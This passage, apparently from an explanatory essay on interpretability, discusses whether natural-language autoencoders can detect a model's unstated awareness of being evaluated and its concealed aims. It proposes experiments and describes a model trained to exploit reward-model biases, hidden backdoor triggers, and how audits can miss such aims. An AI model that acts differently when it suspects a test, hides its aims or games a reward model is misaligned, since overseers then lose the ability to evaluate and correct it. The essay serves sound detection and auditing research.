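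The second experiment used steering. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement, then added or subtracted this difference at every layer. In all six tests, adding the difference made references to evaluation more common, and subtracting it made them less common.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. One chemistry question originally gave laboratory data and asked the model to choose from four lettered options. In the new version, a user says they have just made a compound and wants help identifying it. The rewritten prompts never led to more references to evaluation than the originals, and often led to fewer. Several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

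Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. Šekrst and Geld objected that the model's internal state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial or has a benchmark's usual format.

The first and third experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Tests usually look more artificial than ordinary requests, and the rewriting was meant to make them look less artificial, so both explanations predict the same results. The steering experiment comes closer to distinguishing them, because the researchers derived the steering from a statement about testing and not from a change in style. But adding a representation of testing to a model would probably make the NLA mention tests whichever explanation is correct. The experiment shows that the NLA responds to such a representation when it is present, but not that the model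 forms the same representation when it reads an ordinary benchmark question.

### How to separate a belief from an artificial look

A fairer experiment would vary how a prompt looks independently of whether it is a test. Telling the model that it is being tested wouldn't be enough, because an NLA might only pick up the word "test". The model would have to learn whether it is being tested from something that looks the same in both conditions.

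Researchers could do this by training two copies of a model on documents about an invented company. In the first copy's documents, project numbers that begin with 7 belong to tests of AI systems, and those that begin with 4 belong to real work. The second copy's documents reverse the rule. Both copies then receive exactly the same prompts, half of them artificial and half natural, each with a project number. The same prompt is therefore a test for one copy and real work for the other. The two explanations predict different results:

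| Look of the prompt | Meaning of the project number | References to evaluation if the state represents an artificial look | References to evaluation if it works like a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial | test | many | many |
| artificial | real work | many | few |
| natural | test | few | many |
| natural | real work | few | few |

The effect of the model's information about its situation is

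P(reference to evaluation | number means test) − P(reference to evaluation | number means real work)

where both terms use the same prompts. The look of a prompt can't affect this difference. The NLA should come from the original model, which knows nothing about the project numbers, so that the verbalizer can't supply the answer from its own training. The experiments with secret words suggest that an NLA can still read a model after this kind of additional training.

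Real results might fall between the two columns. A model could reasonably use both an artificial look and the project number as evidence of whether it is being tested. If so, the look should matter less when the number settles whether it is a test. We would not expect a state that represented only the look to change in this way.

The model might also have learned to associate certain numbers with the topic of testing without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. As a second step, researchers could check for this by finding a behaviour that changes when a model learns it is being tested, such as how often it reports a colleague's misconduct. They would then add the difference between the activations for the number's two meanings to conversations that contain no number. If the behaviour changed in the same way, the state would have at least some of the effects people expect of a belief.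 If only the NLA descriptions changed, it would be an overstatement to say the model believes it is being tested.

### Independence, reference and stakes

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that an NLA description should meet to be accepted as an explanation. One of them, independence, requires a check that could prove the explanation wrong and that the verbalizer's training can't have adapted to. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems and tapped out the answers with its hoof. Hans answered correctly until Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know. The horse had been responding to small changes in the questioners' posture, which more correct answers under the old conditions would never have revealed. For an NLA, the independent check is an intervention, and a description would get credit according to how many of its predictions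 came true.

The second condition, reference, requires a report to be about a state and not just caused by it. Fire causes smoke, but smoke isn't a claim about the fire that could be false. An activation helps cause an NLA description, but so do the verbalizer's prompt and its warm-start summaries. Šekrst and Geld therefore want identifying claims and characterizing claims in separate fields, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports.

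The last condition is that the support a description needs depends on the stakes. A description that only suggests where to look next needs less than one used in an audit, where they think an explanation should already have passed an intervention check. They also want every NLA to come with its rate of false claims about the input, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's processing. This assumes that claims about processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the input. Claims about processing are harder to check, but nobody has shown that the assumption is true.

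They also suggest a check that takes few resources and uses the same method as the rabbit experiment. If a description includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news, a researcher could change "soften bad news" to "give bad news bluntly" and compare the reconstructions from the two versions. If the reconstructions are the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its replies become blunter.

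A positive result would have the same weakness as the word "mouse", since adding the idea of bluntness might make any reply blunter. The researcher should therefore look for effects that the edited words don't describe. For example, if the model was softening the news to avoid upsetting the user, the steering might also reduce offers of sympathy later in the conversation. It should have little effect on conversations without bad news.

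### Concealed aims

Anthropic advises treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for the claims where people need it least. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by steering, or a claim about a change of language by searching the training data. But the main reason for building such tools is to detect concealed aims and deliberate deception, and researchers have no list of an ordinary commercial model's true aims to check the descriptions against.

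Models with planted aims provide a partial answer, because researchers know what there is to find. Besides the hidden-objective audit, researchers can use these models to test whether the aim influenced a particular answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit reward-model biases for the best ingredient to put in a soup. It answered "Chocolate". Someone who knew about the planted aim might say that the model chose chocolate to please a reward model. The attribution graph showed that features for reward-model bias contributed only weakly. General recipe features contributed more, which suggests that training had also produced a simple habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the explanation based on the planted aim was partly right.

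A method that finds planted aims could miss aims that arise by themselves, because planted aims may be easier to find. In this case, the model had read documents that described the biases in English, so its internal states probably correspond well to English phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

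Still, an intervention can test a claim about a concealed aim in a commercial model without a list of the model's true aims, so Šekrst and Geld's criticism is too strong if it means that nobody can check such a claim. If a description correctly attributes several odd behaviours to one aim, suppressing the state in question should reduce all of them and leave unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged. A different result could refute the explanation, just as it could in a model with a planted aim. Success would not rule out every other explanation, since several can pass the same intervention test, as Méloux and colleagues found with small networks, but it would give an auditor much better evidence than the description alone.

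### What researchers can test now

The cost of a test depends on what the claim says about the process:

| Claim | Test | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| This state contributed to this answer. | Suppress or replace the state and run the model again. | Training a transcoder, then usually one to two hours to understand each graph, plus time for the interventions |
| The model had planned this word. | Edit an NLA description and steer the model at that point. | Training an NLA, and repeated trials because steering often fails |
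| This state is more common in tests than in ordinary use. | Compare NLA descriptions from many transcripts. | About 1.25 million tokens of description for 50 transcripts with 50 tokens sampled from each |
| The model believes it is being tested. | Vary the look of a prompt and its status independently, then intervene. | Training extra copies of the model, and agreement on what the belief should predict |
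| The model has no concealed aim. | No adequate test | Existing methods miss too much |

Even the first kind of claim can be tested only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. People outside Anthropic can do similar work on open models. The package *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. For a closed commercial model, outsiders must rely on the developer to run the intervention.

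The last row of the table is different because it concerns an absence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a concealed aim. The auditor's method finds such aims 15 per cent of the time, about the best result for NLAs without the training data in the hidden-objective audit, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

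The search has reduced the suspicion only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that attribution graphs would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit.
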